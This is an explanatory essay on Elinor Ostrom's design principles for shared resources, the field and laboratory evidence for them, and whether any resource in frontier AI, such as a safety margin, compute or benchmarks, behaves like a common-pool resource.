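# Ostrom's design principles for shared resources applied to frontier AI and shared compute

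## What did Elinor Ostrom find out about shared resources?

Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) was an American political economist who studied how people who depend on the same fishery, pasture, forest or irrigation canal keep one another from ruining it. In 2009 she became the first woman to win the Nobel prize in economics. Her best-known result is a list of eight "design principles", features she found in institutions that had kept such resources productive for generations, some for more than five hundred years. Whether the list could help govern advanced AI depends on what kind of resource she had in mind and why the rules worked where they did.

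### Two tests for a shared resource

*Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) defines a common-pool resource as one that is costly, though not impossible, to keep people out of, and whose yield is subtractable, meaning that what one user takes is no longer available to anyone else. Ostrom distinguished the resource system from the units people take out of it. A fishing ground is a system, and the fish are its units. Many boats can share the ground, but each fish goes to only one of them, and the ground lasts as long as the boats take fish no faster than the stock replaces them. Her examples also include bridges, parking garages and mainframe computers, whose units are processing time.

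Users of such a system (Ostrom called them "appropriators") can therefore fail one another by taking too much or by leaving the upkeep to others, since a repaired canal also carries water to farmers who did not help repair it.

The two tests together give four kinds of good, which Ostrom (2010), in *Beyond Markets and States*, set out with examples:

| | Use by one leaves less for others | Use by one leaves others with as much |
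|---|---|---|
| Hard to keep people out | Common-pool resources: fisheries, forests, groundwater basins | Public goods: national defence, knowledge, weather forecasts |
| Easy to keep people out | Private goods: food, clothing, cars | Toll goods: theatres, private clubs, daycare centres |

Both tests are matters of degree. Paul Samuelson's 1954 classification had only private and public goods and treated each property as present or absent. Ostrom and her husband Vincent used scales from low to high instead, so a resource can move within the table when fences get cheaper or the number of users grows.

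The table classifies resources regardless of the rules people have made for them. A fishery is under open access if anyone may fish there and no rule limits the catch. If the fishery comes under a village's rules, it is still a common-pool resource but is no longer under open access. Much of Ostrom's disagreement with earlier writers was about this difference between a common-pool resource and open access.

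### Hardin's argument, with numbers

The most important earlier writer was the ecologist Garrett Hardin, whose 1968 article in *Science* made the phrase "the tragedy of the commons" widely known. Hardin imagined a pasture "open to all". Each herder gets all the profit from an extra animal but bears only a share of the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture fails.

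In a simple example, ten fishers share a bay, and each can make an extra trip. The trip earns that fisher 10 but reduces the group's later catches by 20, because it leaves fewer fish to breed. The loss is shared equally, 2 each, so the fisher who makes the trip gains 10 − 2 = 8. This is true whatever the others do. If *k* of them go, a fisher ends up with −2*k* by staying ashore and 10 − 2(*k* + 1) = 8 − 2*k* by going. So all ten go, and each ends up with 10 − 20 = −10, when they could all have stayed ashore and ended up with 0. The other nine fishers bear 18 of the 20 lost to each trip, though they did not choose that trip. Economists call this kind of cost (or benefit) to others an externality.

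Many readers of Hardin concluded that the only remedies are for the state to take over the resource or for someone to divide it into private property. In *Reflections on the Commons* (1990), the book's opening chapter, Ostrom objected that this argument assumes, without examining it, that people who share a resource cannot change the rules they act under. Fishers and herders often can, unlike the prisoners in the famous dilemma, who must act under rules set by the district attorney.

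She also doubted that the two standard remedies work as smoothly as their supporters assumed. Suppose the state fines every extra trip 12. If inspectors catch everyone, the boats stay in port. If they catch half, the expected fine is 6 and the trip still pays 2, so the boats go out. *Inadequate Equilibria vs. Governance of the Commons*, a review of the book, recounts how Ostrom got the same reversal with herders once she allowed for errors in enforcement. Private ownership is difficult to apply to migrating fish because nobody can fence them. Land can be fenced, but the Swiss villagers in Ostrom's first case, who knew both systems well after five centuries of using private fields alongside communal pastures, kept the high pastures in common, where yields were low and unreliable and a herd needed a lot of ground.

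### How she compared the cases

By the mid-1980s there were many field studies of shared resources, but anthropologists, historians and rural sociologists mostly cited people in their own discipline. Ostrom's colleagues at Indiana University soon listed nearly 1,000 cases, and later almost 5,000. They kept a much smaller set, for which someone had done long fieldwork and reported on the resource, its users, the rules in force and the results. *Governing the Commons* examines about a dozen of these closely: mountain commons in Switzerland and Japan, irrigation in Spain, the Philippines and Sri Lanka, fisheries in Turkey, Sri Lanka and Canada, and groundwater basins in southern California, some of which Ostrom had studied herself.

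The rules differed so much, even between Spanish irrigation districts close to one another, that no particular rule could explain why some institutions lasted. Ostrom therefore looked for features that the lasting institutions had in common, and arrived at these eight.

1. Clear boundaries. Everyone knows where the resource ends and who may use it. In Törbel, a Swiss village whose residents formed an association to regulate their alpine pasture in 1483, an outsider who bought land gained no right to the common pasture. The existing holders of rights decided whether to admit newcomers.

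2. Rules that fit the place, with burdens to match benefits. A Törbel regulation of 1517 barred citizens from sending more cows to the alp than they could feed over the winter. A family's own hay thus capped its herd, and checking the rule meant counting cows. Owners usually owed work on the paths and barns in proportion to the cattle they sent up.

3. A say in the rules. Most of those who live under the rules can take part in changing them. All Törbel citizens vote on the village statutes, and the cattle owners meet every year to discuss policy and elect officials.

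4. Monitoring by the users, or by people who answer to them. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about 100 fishers draw lots each September for named fishing sites. Each then moves one site east every day until January, and one site west every day after that. Whoever has the best site on a given morning will be there early and will see any intruder, so, as Ostrom pointed out, the rotation produces the monitoring as a by-product.

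5. Graduated sanctions, which start small and rise with the seriousness and repetition of the offence. In the Japanese villages, patrolmen on horseback could demand cash and sake from someone they caught on closed land. The offender also forfeited the harvest and had to pay the village to get tools and horses back. At the far end stood ostracism and banishment.

6. Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes. Valencia's water court has met for centuries on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. The elected heads of the canals hear the parties without lawyers and rule at once, and the head of the canal in dispute sits out the decision.

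7. Freedom to organise. Outside authorities leave the users' right to make their own rules unchallenged. Turkish legislation gave fishing co-operatives jurisdiction over "local arrangements", and Alanya's local officials accept the signed list of sites every year. A later restatement, *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, adds that users hold long-term rights to the resource itself.

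8. Nested institutions, for resources that belong to a larger system. Rule-making, monitoring and enforcement happen in several layers. Each Valencia canal runs its own affairs, while the heads of seven canals meet as a second tribunal to decide when low-water procedures should start on all of them. A related and looser idea is polycentric governance, meaning several centres of authority that are partly independent of one another. Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues had introduced it in 1961 to describe American cities, as Ostrom recalled in her Nobel lecture.

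### What the failures lacked

Ostrom scored fourteen cases against her design principles. The six she judged robust met every principle that applied to them. None of the five failures met more than three principles. She called the other three cases fragile, including Alanya, where the fishing rotation worked well but nothing limited how many licensed fishers could join it.

The perfect record of the robust cases is weak evidence by itself, because Ostrom had drawn the principles from long-lived institutions. The failures are stronger evidence, as is a comparison over time of three groundwater basins under Los Angeles. The basins met two principles while their users were depleting them, and all eight after those users had negotiated limits. The sample is still small. Ostrom called the list "quite speculative" and declined to say that the principles were necessary conditions, a question that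 later statistical and laboratory studies examined. She also restricted the scope of her claims. The largest case had about 15,000 users, every resource lay within one country, and she excluded resources whose users had market power or did significant harm to outsiders.

The fishery at Bodrum, some 400 kilometres west of Alanya, had almost none of the principles in place. It did well until the 1970s, when the government encouraged some fishers to build trawlers but rarely enforced the rule that kept trawlers three miles offshore. The first trawlers made money, which drew in more boats, until the fleet earned less than it spent. The yearly catch stayed about the same, but each boat had to work harder for its share. Six groups with different interests were by then competing for the same fish. A local co-operative tried to mediate between small boats, trawlers and newcomers, but it had disappeared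 by 1983. Ostrom scored Bodrum, together with the similar fishery in the Bay of Izmir, "no" on seven principles: boundaries, fitting rules, a say in the rules, monitoring, graduated sanctions, dispute settlement and nesting. She scored both "weak" on the eighth, the right to organise.

The collapse at Mawelle, in Sri Lanka, is in some ways more instructive, because the fishers there had good rules. They hauled huge nets from a beach with room for only two at a time, and took turns in an elaborate order that gave everyone a chance at the best hours. An anthropologist who lived there for two years never saw a quarrel over whose turn it was. But the village could not keep out new nets. Twenty or thirty would have been enough. The government set a limit in 1933, but investors with political connections got round it, and in 1966 police stood by for weeks to make sure that 24 more nets joined the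 rotation. The rotation still shared out the fishing fairly, but among so many nets that by 1971 the average one went into the water only seven times a year. Mawelle lacked clear boundaries and, above all, the recognised right to set its own limits.

### Conditional compliance

In all the lasting cases, users either watched for rule-breaking themselves or paid for it to be done, even though Hardin's logic, applied to enforcement, implies that nobody should bother. Someone who spends the evening watching the canal gives up their own time, while the benefit goes to every farmer along it.

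Ostrom's explanation builds on work by the political scientist Margaret Levi, who had asked why most people pay their taxes. Levi's answer was "quasi-voluntary", or conditional, compliance. People obey a rule as long as they see that most others obey it and that violators get caught, because they don't want to be the sucker who holds back while everyone else helps themselves.

If the ten fishers in the earlier example agree to stay ashore, one who cheats gains 8. But if the others notice, decide the agreement is over and go out too, everyone loses 10, and loses it again the next season. Staying ashore makes sense for a fisher who is confident that the other nine will do the same. A fisher who expects them all to go out would lose 18 by staying ashore, instead of the 10 they would lose by joining in.

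Users decide whether to follow the rules based on what they know about each other, so monitoring benefits the person who does it. A farmer who watches the canal and sees no theft learns that it is still safe to obey the rules. Good rules also make monitoring easy. In Valencia, the next farmer in line is already waiting at the gate for water and has good reason to notice if the neighbour takes too long. Some communities also paid for monitoring. In Törbel, the official who enforced the winter-feeding rule kept half the fines.

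It also explains why the fines could be so low. Record books for 1443 and 1486 survive from Castellón, an irrigation district organised much like Valencia's. Guards and farmers brought 441 cases in 1443 and 499 in 1486, and most fines were a few pennies at most, although the rules allowed far more. Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 chances a year to take water out of turn, or 25,000 in all. With roughly 200 recorded thefts, the rate was 0.8 percent. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, it would be only about 3 percent.

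A small fine stops the theft and slightly damages the offender's reputation. It also shows the offender that the guards are awake, and so other people are probably not getting away with theft either. A crushing fine on a usually honest farmer with a dying crop would mainly cause resentment. Penalties rise for repeat offenders because they threaten everyone's confidence. *Inadequate Equilibria vs. Governance of the Commons* compares the small fine to an easy test of whether enforcement still works, but also raises the fair doubt that people may treat a fine as a price. This apparently happened in a well-known daycare study, where parents came late more often once there was a fine for it. In Ostrom's villages, the loss of face and the threat of higher penalties probably prevented this, though her cases don't let us separate these effects from that of the fine itself.

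A community can tolerate more cheating when each violation does less harm. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in one Japanese village was stealing wood from the commons, and nearly everyone knew it. The arrangement survived because people took only what they desperately needed and expected the bad times to pass. In another village, Shiwa, a severe drought tempted people to break the irrigation dikes. A single break could do so much damage that all the adult men, including the regular guards, patrolled together every night and watched one another until the emergency ended.

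### A few terms from AI

In AI, the counterparts of the fishers and herders would mostly be companies. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Training takes compute, which is processing power that engineers measure in operations (FLOP) or chip-hours. It produces model weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model responds to what people type into it. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model, and copying the weights takes nothing away from the original.

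## How strong is the evidence for the eight principles?

Ostrom's own fourteen cases could not settle whether her eight principles were right. By 2010, researchers had spent twenty years studying other forests, canals and fishing grounds, and their reports made a better test possible, on more cases.

### Counting the field studies

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, gathered 91 studies that appeared after Ostrom's book. They scored each study on how well it supported the principles, from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). Two people scored every study, and the lower score counted when they disagreed. The mean was 3.73, slightly below "moderately supportive".

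Much of the opposition came from theory. Support averaged 3.85 in the 46 detailed case studies, 4.04 in the 28 syntheses of several cases and 3.50 in the eight statistical studies, but 2.33 in the nine abstract works. Critics most often attacked the first principle, clear boundaries, as too rigid. Herders in the Sahel, for example, share overlapping zones and negotiate access as the need arises. Several of these critics did not want open access either. The 31 studies that never mentioned Ostrom's list were slightly more favourable than the 60 that did (3.97 against 3.60), though the difference could be chance. These averages give no sign that people who set out to test the list were inclined to confirm it.

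The team then took 77 cases from the detailed studies and recorded whether each community had managed its resource well over the long term or had clearly failed. They also recorded whether each principle was present or absent, leaving a blank where the original author did not say. Three of the principles contain two requirements each, so the team split each of those into two, which gave eleven features. In the table below, a case supports a feature if the community had it and succeeded, or lacked it and failed.

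| Feature | Present in successes | Present in failures | Supporting cases per opposing case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries: who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 | 5.3 |
| 1. Clear boundaries: where the resource ends | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 | 2.2 |
| 2. Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 5.0 |
| 2. Burdens match benefits | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 10.0 |
| 3. A say in the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 | 2.8 |
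| 4. Someone monitors | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 | 3.8 |
| 4. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 | 11.7 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 | 2.3 |
| 6. Cheap dispute settlement | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 | 3.2 |
| 7. Freedom to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.2 |
| 8. Nested institutions | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.0 |

Every feature has at least twice as many supporting cases as opposing ones, but the strength of the evidence varies a lot. Clear rules about who may use the resource separate successes from failures much better than clear rules about the resource's boundaries. More than a third of the failures had monitors of some kind, but only one failure in nine had monitors who answered to the users.

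Nested institutions have the weakest support. If they were unrelated to success, an association as strong as the one in the table would still appear about 6.5 percent of the time, compared with less than 5 percent for every other feature. The two-to-one ratio also overstates the evidence for nesting. Of the 51 cases that reported on it, 34 counted as support, but about 29 would have done so by chance, because 40 had nested institutions and 31 succeeded.

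Cox and colleagues used these results to split three of the principles in two, and left the other five as Ostrom wrote them. They separated the two kinds of boundary from each other, local fit from matching burdens to benefits, and monitoring the users from monitoring the resource, with both kinds of monitoring done by people accountable to the users. One reason for splitting monitoring was a comparison of four American oyster fisheries, in which the two that surveyed their stocks seemed more sustainable. The table does not test this split, because the team had divided monitoring differently when they coded the cases.

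### Principles in combination

Counting cases one feature at a time does not show whether the features work separately or only together. In *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016) recoded 69 of the same cases (25 forests, 24 irrigation systems and 20 fisheries). They also used a stricter standard for success, under which the resource must not have deteriorated and its users must not have had serious conflict or distrust. The 39 cases that met this standard had an average of 8.7 of the eleven features, while the 30 that failed had 4.3.

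Among communities with fewer than six features, 30 percent of the irrigation systems succeeded, 20 percent of the forests and none of the fisheries. With more than nine, the figures were 86, 83 and 100 percent. (The paper also states that every case with ten or eleven features succeeded, which does not fit these numbers.)

The team used qualitative comparative analysis to find out which combinations of features mattered. This method records each feature as present or absent in each case, then uses Boolean algebra to find the shortest combinations that go with an outcome. It requires complete data, which only 27 of the 69 cases had. In those cases, most of the successful combinations included clear resource boundaries, burdens matched to benefits, accountable monitors and dispute settlement, and each combination added five or six further features. One combination lacked a say in the rules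 and the freedom to organise, and another lacked rules suited to local conditions and graduated sanctions. Communities could apparently manage without one or two of the features, but no combination of just a few was enough.

Irrigation systems and forests could each succeed with every feature except nesting, or with every feature except a say in the rules. Fisheries needed all eleven features. Yet when the team mapped which features occurred together across all 69 cases, successful fisheries had fewer features in common than successful irrigation systems did, and they seldom had graduated sanctions or accountable monitors. Gaps in the reports probably explain much of this conflict. Nobody had recorded whether sanctions were graduated in 12 of the 20 fisheries, or whom the monitors answered to in 13. At most seven fisheries therefore had complete data, which is too few to establish what fisheries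 need.

The failures were more alike, and most lacked rules suited to local conditions, burdens in proportion to benefits, accountable monitors and graduated sanctions. Baggio and colleagues suggest that how much the other features matter depends on how much the resource moves. A farmer at the end of a canal only has to look upstream to see why the water has not come, so monitoring is practical and valuable there. Tuna boats spread over a wide area of sea are hard to watch, so it matters more to settle who may fish at all.

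### How good are the cases?

All these numbers depend on what fieldworkers chose to study and record. Researchers are drawn to commons that have lasted for centuries and to ones that have collapsed. Communities with middling results attract less interest, and when an author's verdict was ambiguous, Cox's team left the outcome blank. Comparing clear successes with clear failures tends to make the principles look more decisive than they would in an ordinary sample of villages. It also doesn't show how often communities succeed.

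Missing data is a second problem. Only 22 of the 77 cases had enough information about burdens and benefits to be included in the table, and only 36 had enough about sanctions. Someone explaining why a village did well has good reason to describe its rules in detail, but may not look as hard for the same rules in a village that did badly.

Finally, the measure of success partly overlaps with the principles. Baggio's team refer readers to a companion paper for a fuller account of their measure, and that paper counts collective-choice arrangements as part of success. Such arrangements, which give users a say in the rules, are also the third principle, so some of the association between the principles and success may be true by definition.

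Researchers have since tried to avoid the gaps by collecting the same information at every site themselves. In *Assessing the institutional foundations of adaptive water governance in South India*, Vallury, Shin and colleagues (2022) worked with a non-profit, the Foundation for Ecological Security, in 50 irrigation villages. They read each village's rule books and minutes, interviewed the water committee, and held separate discussions with male and female farmers. The highly successful villages had 7.9 of the eleven features on average, the moderately successful 6.5 and the least successful 5.7. As in the older cases, more successful villages had more of the features, but the difference was smaller.

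The new data still have the selection problem, because the foundation was already helping these villages write their rules. Thirty-seven of the 50 counted as highly successful and only six as clearly unsuccessful. Surprisingly, only three of the villages had accountable monitors, even though these had the highest ratio in Cox's table. Vallury's team speculate that the foundation was doing the monitoring itself.

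The paper concludes that eight of the features are necessary, meaning that self-governance will fail if any one is missing. But the highly successful villages averaged 7.9 features, which would be impossible if each had at least those eight. The combinations of features that the analysis found also account for less than half of the success in the sample. The paper also found, more believably, that small villages could succeed without graduated sanctions or without official recognition, provided they had the other features. Having all the features did not guarantee the best results. Nagamvaripalle had every one, but its reservoir was so large for its 35 households that the committee struggled to check whether farmers were doing their share of the maintenance.

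*Social-Ecological Institutional Fit in Volunteer-Based Organizations* (Whittaker, Crippen and colleagues, 2021) studied members of 31 voluntary organisations that look after lakes in Vilas County, Wisconsin. They have much less at stake than the Indian villagers, who farm with the water they share. More than half the lakefront houses in the county are holiday or occasional homes. Graduated sanctions, dispute settlement and support from town committees or consultants appeared in the combinations of conditions behind several good outcomes, such as winning a grant or keeping out an invasive water weed. Very clear water depended mainly on the lake being deep and fed by springs or groundwater.

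The team take this as evidence that the principles also work where people do not depend on the resource for a living. They may be right, but they had 17 possible conditions to explain 31 organisations, and they chose those conditions partly by going back and forth between the analysis and the cases. With so many conditions, it is easy to find combinations that fit perfectly, as theirs did.

### Cause and effect

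Even complete data on a fair sample would not settle whether a principle causes success. Two studies of forest guards in India, for example, found opposite patterns. In the first, which Cox and colleagues cite, forests in the Kumaon Himalaya were in better condition where villages employed a guard for more months. The later study, of 95 community forests, found that those with guards were in worse condition. The researchers had expected guarded forests to be in better condition, and concluded that villagers were hiring guards because their forests were already in trouble.

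Success could also produce the conditions that the principles describe. A community with a thriving fishery can afford to pay monitors, and a government has little reason to interfere with it. Or something else could produce both. Two early critics, Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor, thought the more basic feature of Ostrom's successful cases was that each was a community of people who were vulnerable to one another. In the Nkayi District of Zimbabwe, the village that apparently managed its water best also stood out for its farming, its other joint activities and its public social occasions. People there preferred to talk until they agreed rather than impose penalties. If this kind of trust lets people both write good rules and follow them, copying the rules into a place without trust may achieve little.

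A community can also adopt a principle on paper without fully applying it. Three forest communities in Maharashtra all had graduated penalties in their rules, but only the one that managed its forest well enforced them strictly.

The political scientist Arun Agrawal made a broader objection in 2002. He argued that Ostrom's principles describe what long-lasting institutions have in common but omit conditions that may change a rule's effect, such as the size of the group, differences among its members, the properties of the resource, the kind of government above it and markets. Among 48 irrigation communities in southern India, those with closer ties to towns and markets cooperated less. In Papua New Guinea, fishing communities near markets had probably overfished the more valuable species. A community may keep all its rules and still lose control of the resource when outsiders start buying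 the catch or members find other ways to earn a living.

Cox's team accepted that the list is incomplete. They replied that this does not weaken the empirical support for the principles on it, and that the principles should be read as raising the chance of success without guaranteeing it. They also proposed combining them with a more diagnostic approach, in which one first identifies the type of problem and then looks for arrangements that have worked for that type. This answers the charge of incompleteness well, but it does not address causation. If an omitted condition such as trust or isolation from markets produces both the principles and the success, the association in the table is real, but adopting a principle would not help. Baggio's sector comparison and Vallury's measures of village size partly answer Agrawal, since they let the effect of a rule vary with its setting, but they include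 only a few of the conditions he had in mind.

### Experiments with talking and fines

Cause is much easier to establish in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides who may talk and who may penalise others. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) had groups draw on a common pool under three arrangements. Some groups could talk, once or repeatedly. Others could not talk but could repeatedly penalise one another. The rest talked once and could then repeatedly penalise one another.

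Standard game theory predicted that none of this would matter, because talk is not binding. Ostrom (2007) noted in *Why Do We Need Laboratory Experiments in Political Science?* that, in theory, nobody would pay to impose penalties, just as nobody would watch the canal.

In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, Janssen and colleagues (2010) summarize early experiments in which people did not behave as predicted. When people decided alone and anonymously, they took far too much. When they could talk face to face, they did much better, even though each person's choices stayed anonymous. They were also willing to pay to fine one another. Fining raised the group's earnings before the cost of the fines was subtracted, but in several experiments that cost exceeded the gain. Groups had a net gain when they could talk and decide for themselves whether to have fines and how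 large to make them.

Janssen's team, which included Ostrom, wanted a game closer to real harvesting. Five people moved figures around a 29-by-29 grid on a screen and collected tokens worth two cents each. The grid started with 210 tokens, and new ones grew at a rate that depended on how many were left nearby. If everyone collected tokens as fast as they could, the grid soon emptied and the group collected little more than the original 210. If they kept the grid about half full and cleared it only at the end, they could expect to collect up to 665 tokens in four minutes.

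In the experiment, 165 people in 33 groups played six rounds each. In three rounds, players could send text messages before the round, pay one token to take two from another player during it, or both. In the other three, they could do neither. Some groups had these options in the first three rounds and others in the last three.

Groups that started with neither option emptied the grid in about 90 seconds, and even faster in the second and third rounds. Once they could send messages, they earned significantly more. A common plan was for nobody to harvest for a set time while the tokens grew back. Groups that began with messages kept earning about as much after they could no longer send them.

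When groups that could not send messages gained the option to punish after three rounds without it, they earned significantly less, even before subtracting the cost of the penalties. Players in these groups said they were reluctant to punish because they feared retaliation, and 13 percent of those punished did retaliate. When players could send messages, the main reason they gave for punishing someone was that the person had broken an agreement. But even then punishment may have done some damage. Among groups that had both options and then lost them, earnings fell in those that had used the penalties but not in those that never had.

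A later experiment, reported in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, had a similar result in a different game. Penalties that players imposed on each other did not raise cooperation, whether or not the players could talk, but agreements that nobody could enforce did.

This is fairly good evidence for one part of Ostrom's explanation, that people cooperate more when they can agree on what to do, and that a penalty that enforces an agreement differs from one that a stranger imposes for their own reasons. The experiments provide little evidence about boundaries, nesting or recognition by governments. The penalties in Janssen's game were a fixed size, so comparing them with graduated penalties requires other experiments. The players were undergraduates who could lose a few dollars at most. In *Science paper*, a note on Janssen's website, the team say that they do not offer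 a general solution to governing shared resources and are not sure exactly why talking works so well.

### Using the evidence elsewhere

Cox and colleagues could not tell from their data whether the principles hold for larger systems, because all their cases were communities. They thought it plausible that matching burdens to benefits, dispute settlement, nesting and a say in the rules would be useful at higher levels of government. Paul Stern has considered the same question for emerging technologies. Nesting has the weakest support in small systems, though it is an obvious candidate for large ones.

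For an institution unlike those in the cases, the principles are most useful as a checklist. The absence of a principle is probably stronger evidence of failure than its presence is of success. In Cox's table, 22 of the 24 communities without clear rules about who could use the resource failed, while 31 of the 39 with such rules succeeded. But these proportions come from villages and fishing grounds, so they can't be used as the odds for AI companies. They also don't show that adding a missing principle would rescue a failing institution.

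The explanation behind the principles may apply to AI better than the counts do, since talking and agreed penalties also helped strangers from different villages cooperate. To rely on that explanation, one would have to show that AI developers can see what their rivals are doing, expect to deal with them again, and can survive a few violations while the penalties take effect.

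## What would the shared resource be in frontier AI?

The farmers and fishers Ostrom studied could see what they shared. In AI, it is much less obvious what the shared resource is, or whether there is one. Some people who describe AI as a commons mean society's capacity to absorb its effects. Others mean a margin of safety that every risky project reduces, the industry's public reputation, or inputs such as data and chips. Each of these is a common-pool resource only if it is difficult to keep people from using it and one person's use leaves less for others.

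### Society's capacity to absorb AI

Samuel (2023) compared AI with greenhouse gases in the Vox article *AI is a “tragedy of the commons.” We’ve got solutions for that*. The atmosphere can absorb only a limited amount of these gases before the climate tips into disaster, and any company can argue that if it holds back, a competitor will use the remaining capacity. For AI, the shared resource is society's limited capacity to absorb the technology's effects. Samuel found the comparison hopeful because Ostrom had shown that people can manage such resources. She also noticed that people were already proposing some of Ostrom's principles without knowing it. Tracking advanced chips would be a form of monitoring, legal liability a form of sanction, and international coordination a form of nesting.

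This candidate passes the first test easily, since only a law could stop a company from releasing products that put people out of work or flood the courts with fake evidence. It partly passes the second. If a country can retrain 100,000 workers a year and one company's product displaces 80,000, the country can retrain only 20,000 others that year. But places on a retraining course don't help an overloaded court, so this candidate is a collection of separate capacities, and nobody has a common unit for measuring them.

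The size of these resources also changes. Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026) introduced "Silicon Boundaries", thresholds beyond which AI's contribution to instability outweighs its benefits. Jakob Thomä, whose organisation Theia Finance Labs worked on the idea, contrasted them with climate thresholds, which are set by physics. Strong institutions and better digital literacy move the social thresholds further away, and weak institutions bring them closer. Fishers who disagree about how many fish are left at least agree on what to count, but the research programme still has to develop indicators for these thresholds.

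### A shared margin of safety

A narrower candidate comes from Katja Grace, lead researcher at AI Impacts. *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace, 2023), an essay for Time, describes a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but each person is tempted to sprint before someone clumsier does, and if the ice breaks they all fall in. Grace was arguing against racing and did not call the ice a commons, but it would pass both tests, because nobody can easily keep the others off it, and the more weight it carries, the less it can take from the next person.

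AI is like the ice only if one developer's risk makes the others' work more dangerous. Suppose each developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, whatever the others do. With five developers the total chance is 4.9 percent, and with ten it is 9.6 percent. The newcomers have imposed a risk on everyone, which is an externality, but each of the first five is no more likely to cause a catastrophe than before. A fishery is different, because a new boat leaves fewer fish for the old ones. Now suppose competition makes all ten developers hurry, doubling each one's chance to 2 percent. The total is then 18.3 percent, and the newcomers have used up some of the first five's safety.

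A model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives theoretical support to this second picture. In the model, firms compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives. Nobody has measured this effect in real companies, but the model shows how safety could be subtractable without being a physical stock.

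The margin of safety in frontier AI may run out without warning, which few fisheries do. Fishers at Bodrum could tell from their shrinking catches that something was wrong, even if they failed to act on it.

### The industry's reputation

One candidate is the industry's reputation, since an accident at one AI company could make voters and legislators distrust all of them. Each company benefits from this reputation whether or not it has earned it, and misconduct by one leaves less trust for the others. Ordinary business doesn't use up this trust, so reputation is subtractable only when a company behaves badly. Its advantage over the other candidates is that companies suffer directly when they damage it, which gives them a motive to police one another. Most of the evidence on whether companies act on that motive comes from the nuclear and chemical industries.

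Reputation, however, is a poor choice of resource to protect, because an industry can keep its good name while the danger grows, as long as the public doesn't find out. A company that cares only about reputation has a reason to hide accidents as well as to prevent them.

### The layers of the supply chain

Most academic work on AI as a commons is about the materials that go into AI. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, brought much of this work together in a table whose rows are five layers of AI that people might hold in common and whose columns are Ostrom's eight principles. An institution can occupy several of the forty cells. For example, a group of hospitals that trains a shared model while each keeps its patients' records to itself belongs in the data and compute rows. It is strong on boundaries and monitoring, because everyone knows who takes part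 and what they contribute, but weak on graduated sanctions, because its only penalty is expulsion.

The table below lists the layers and what Garrido-Merchán considers subtractable in each. The last column applies Ostrom's two tests to the resource itself.

| Layer | What it includes | What is subtractable, according to Garrido-Merchán | Closest of Ostrom's four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Text, images and speech for training and testing | The labour and servers that keep a collection usable | Public good if anyone may copy it, toll good behind a licence |
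| Compute | Chips, data centres and cloud services | Processing time | Private good |
| Models | Weights, and the interfaces people use them through | Control over how the developer releases the model | Toll good behind a paid interface, public good once the weights are out |
| Knowledge and evaluation | Benchmarks, documentation and open software | Maintenance | Mostly public good |
| Energy | Electricity and cooling water | The electricity and water | Private good where there is a meter, common-pool resource where many users draw on one aquifer |

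Compute is the clearest example of a resource where one person's use leaves less for others, but its owner can easily refuse access. It becomes a common-pool resource mainly among people who already have a right to use the same machines, as in shared computing facilities. Energy is a serious problem for towns near data centres. Garrido-Merchán cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, 1.5 percent of the global total, and will use about 945 by 2030. But AI developers share power grids and rivers with homes, farms and factories, so those resources aren't specific to AI.

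Garrido-Merchán also rated how far institutions have developed in each cell, on a four-point scale. In his ratings, data was the most evenly developed layer, energy was the weakest layer, and graduated sanctions was the weakest principle. He calls the result a map rather than a measurement because the ratings are his own judgement of the literature.

He also claims that institutions last when they pool several layers and are fragile when they pool only one. This makes sense, because a community that shares a model's weights but has no chips to train the next one still depends on whoever owns the chips. His main example of a broader arrangement is BLOOM, an openly licensed model with 176 billion parameters that an open scientific collaboration trained on a public supercomputer. But BLOOM dates from 2022, and the method that lets hospitals train a model together dates from 2017. The claim about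 durability is still a hypothesis because AI does not yet have a record of lasting and failed institutions like the one Ostrom used.

### Does upkeep make a copied resource subtractable?

A model's weights fail the second test, like anything else people can copy freely. Garrido-Merchán, following later work by Charlotte Hess and Ostrom on knowledge, argues that the weights themselves don't have to be scarce as long as some part of maintaining the resource is, so that too much use or too little upkeep would degrade it. Anyone can copy a dataset for free, but someone has to document it, remove duplicates, pay for the servers and defend the licence.

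Needing upkeep doesn't make a resource subtractable, which would mean that one person's use leaves less for others. Flood walls need repairs and weather forecasts need staff, but protecting one household from a flood leaves no less protection for the house next door. If upkeep were enough, almost every public good would be a common-pool resource, and Ostrom's distinction between the two would mean little. Garrido-Merchán's case for the model layer is especially weak. He correctly points out that the developer decides whether to release the weights, but that is about keeping people out. He is also right that information about how developers built their models is scarce, but that is because companies don't publish it. Neither point shows that one person's use leaves less for another.

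Still, the argument does include some real common-pool resources alongside the ones that can be copied. A volunteer who maintains open software can answer only so many requests in an evening, so the volunteer's time is subtractable even though the software isn't. Benchmarks are a better example than Garrido-Merchán allows, because a particular kind of use spoils them, whereas he treats their decline as a failure of maintenance. Once developers train models on a benchmark's questions, a high score no longer shows that a model can solve new problems, and everyone else loses a good test.

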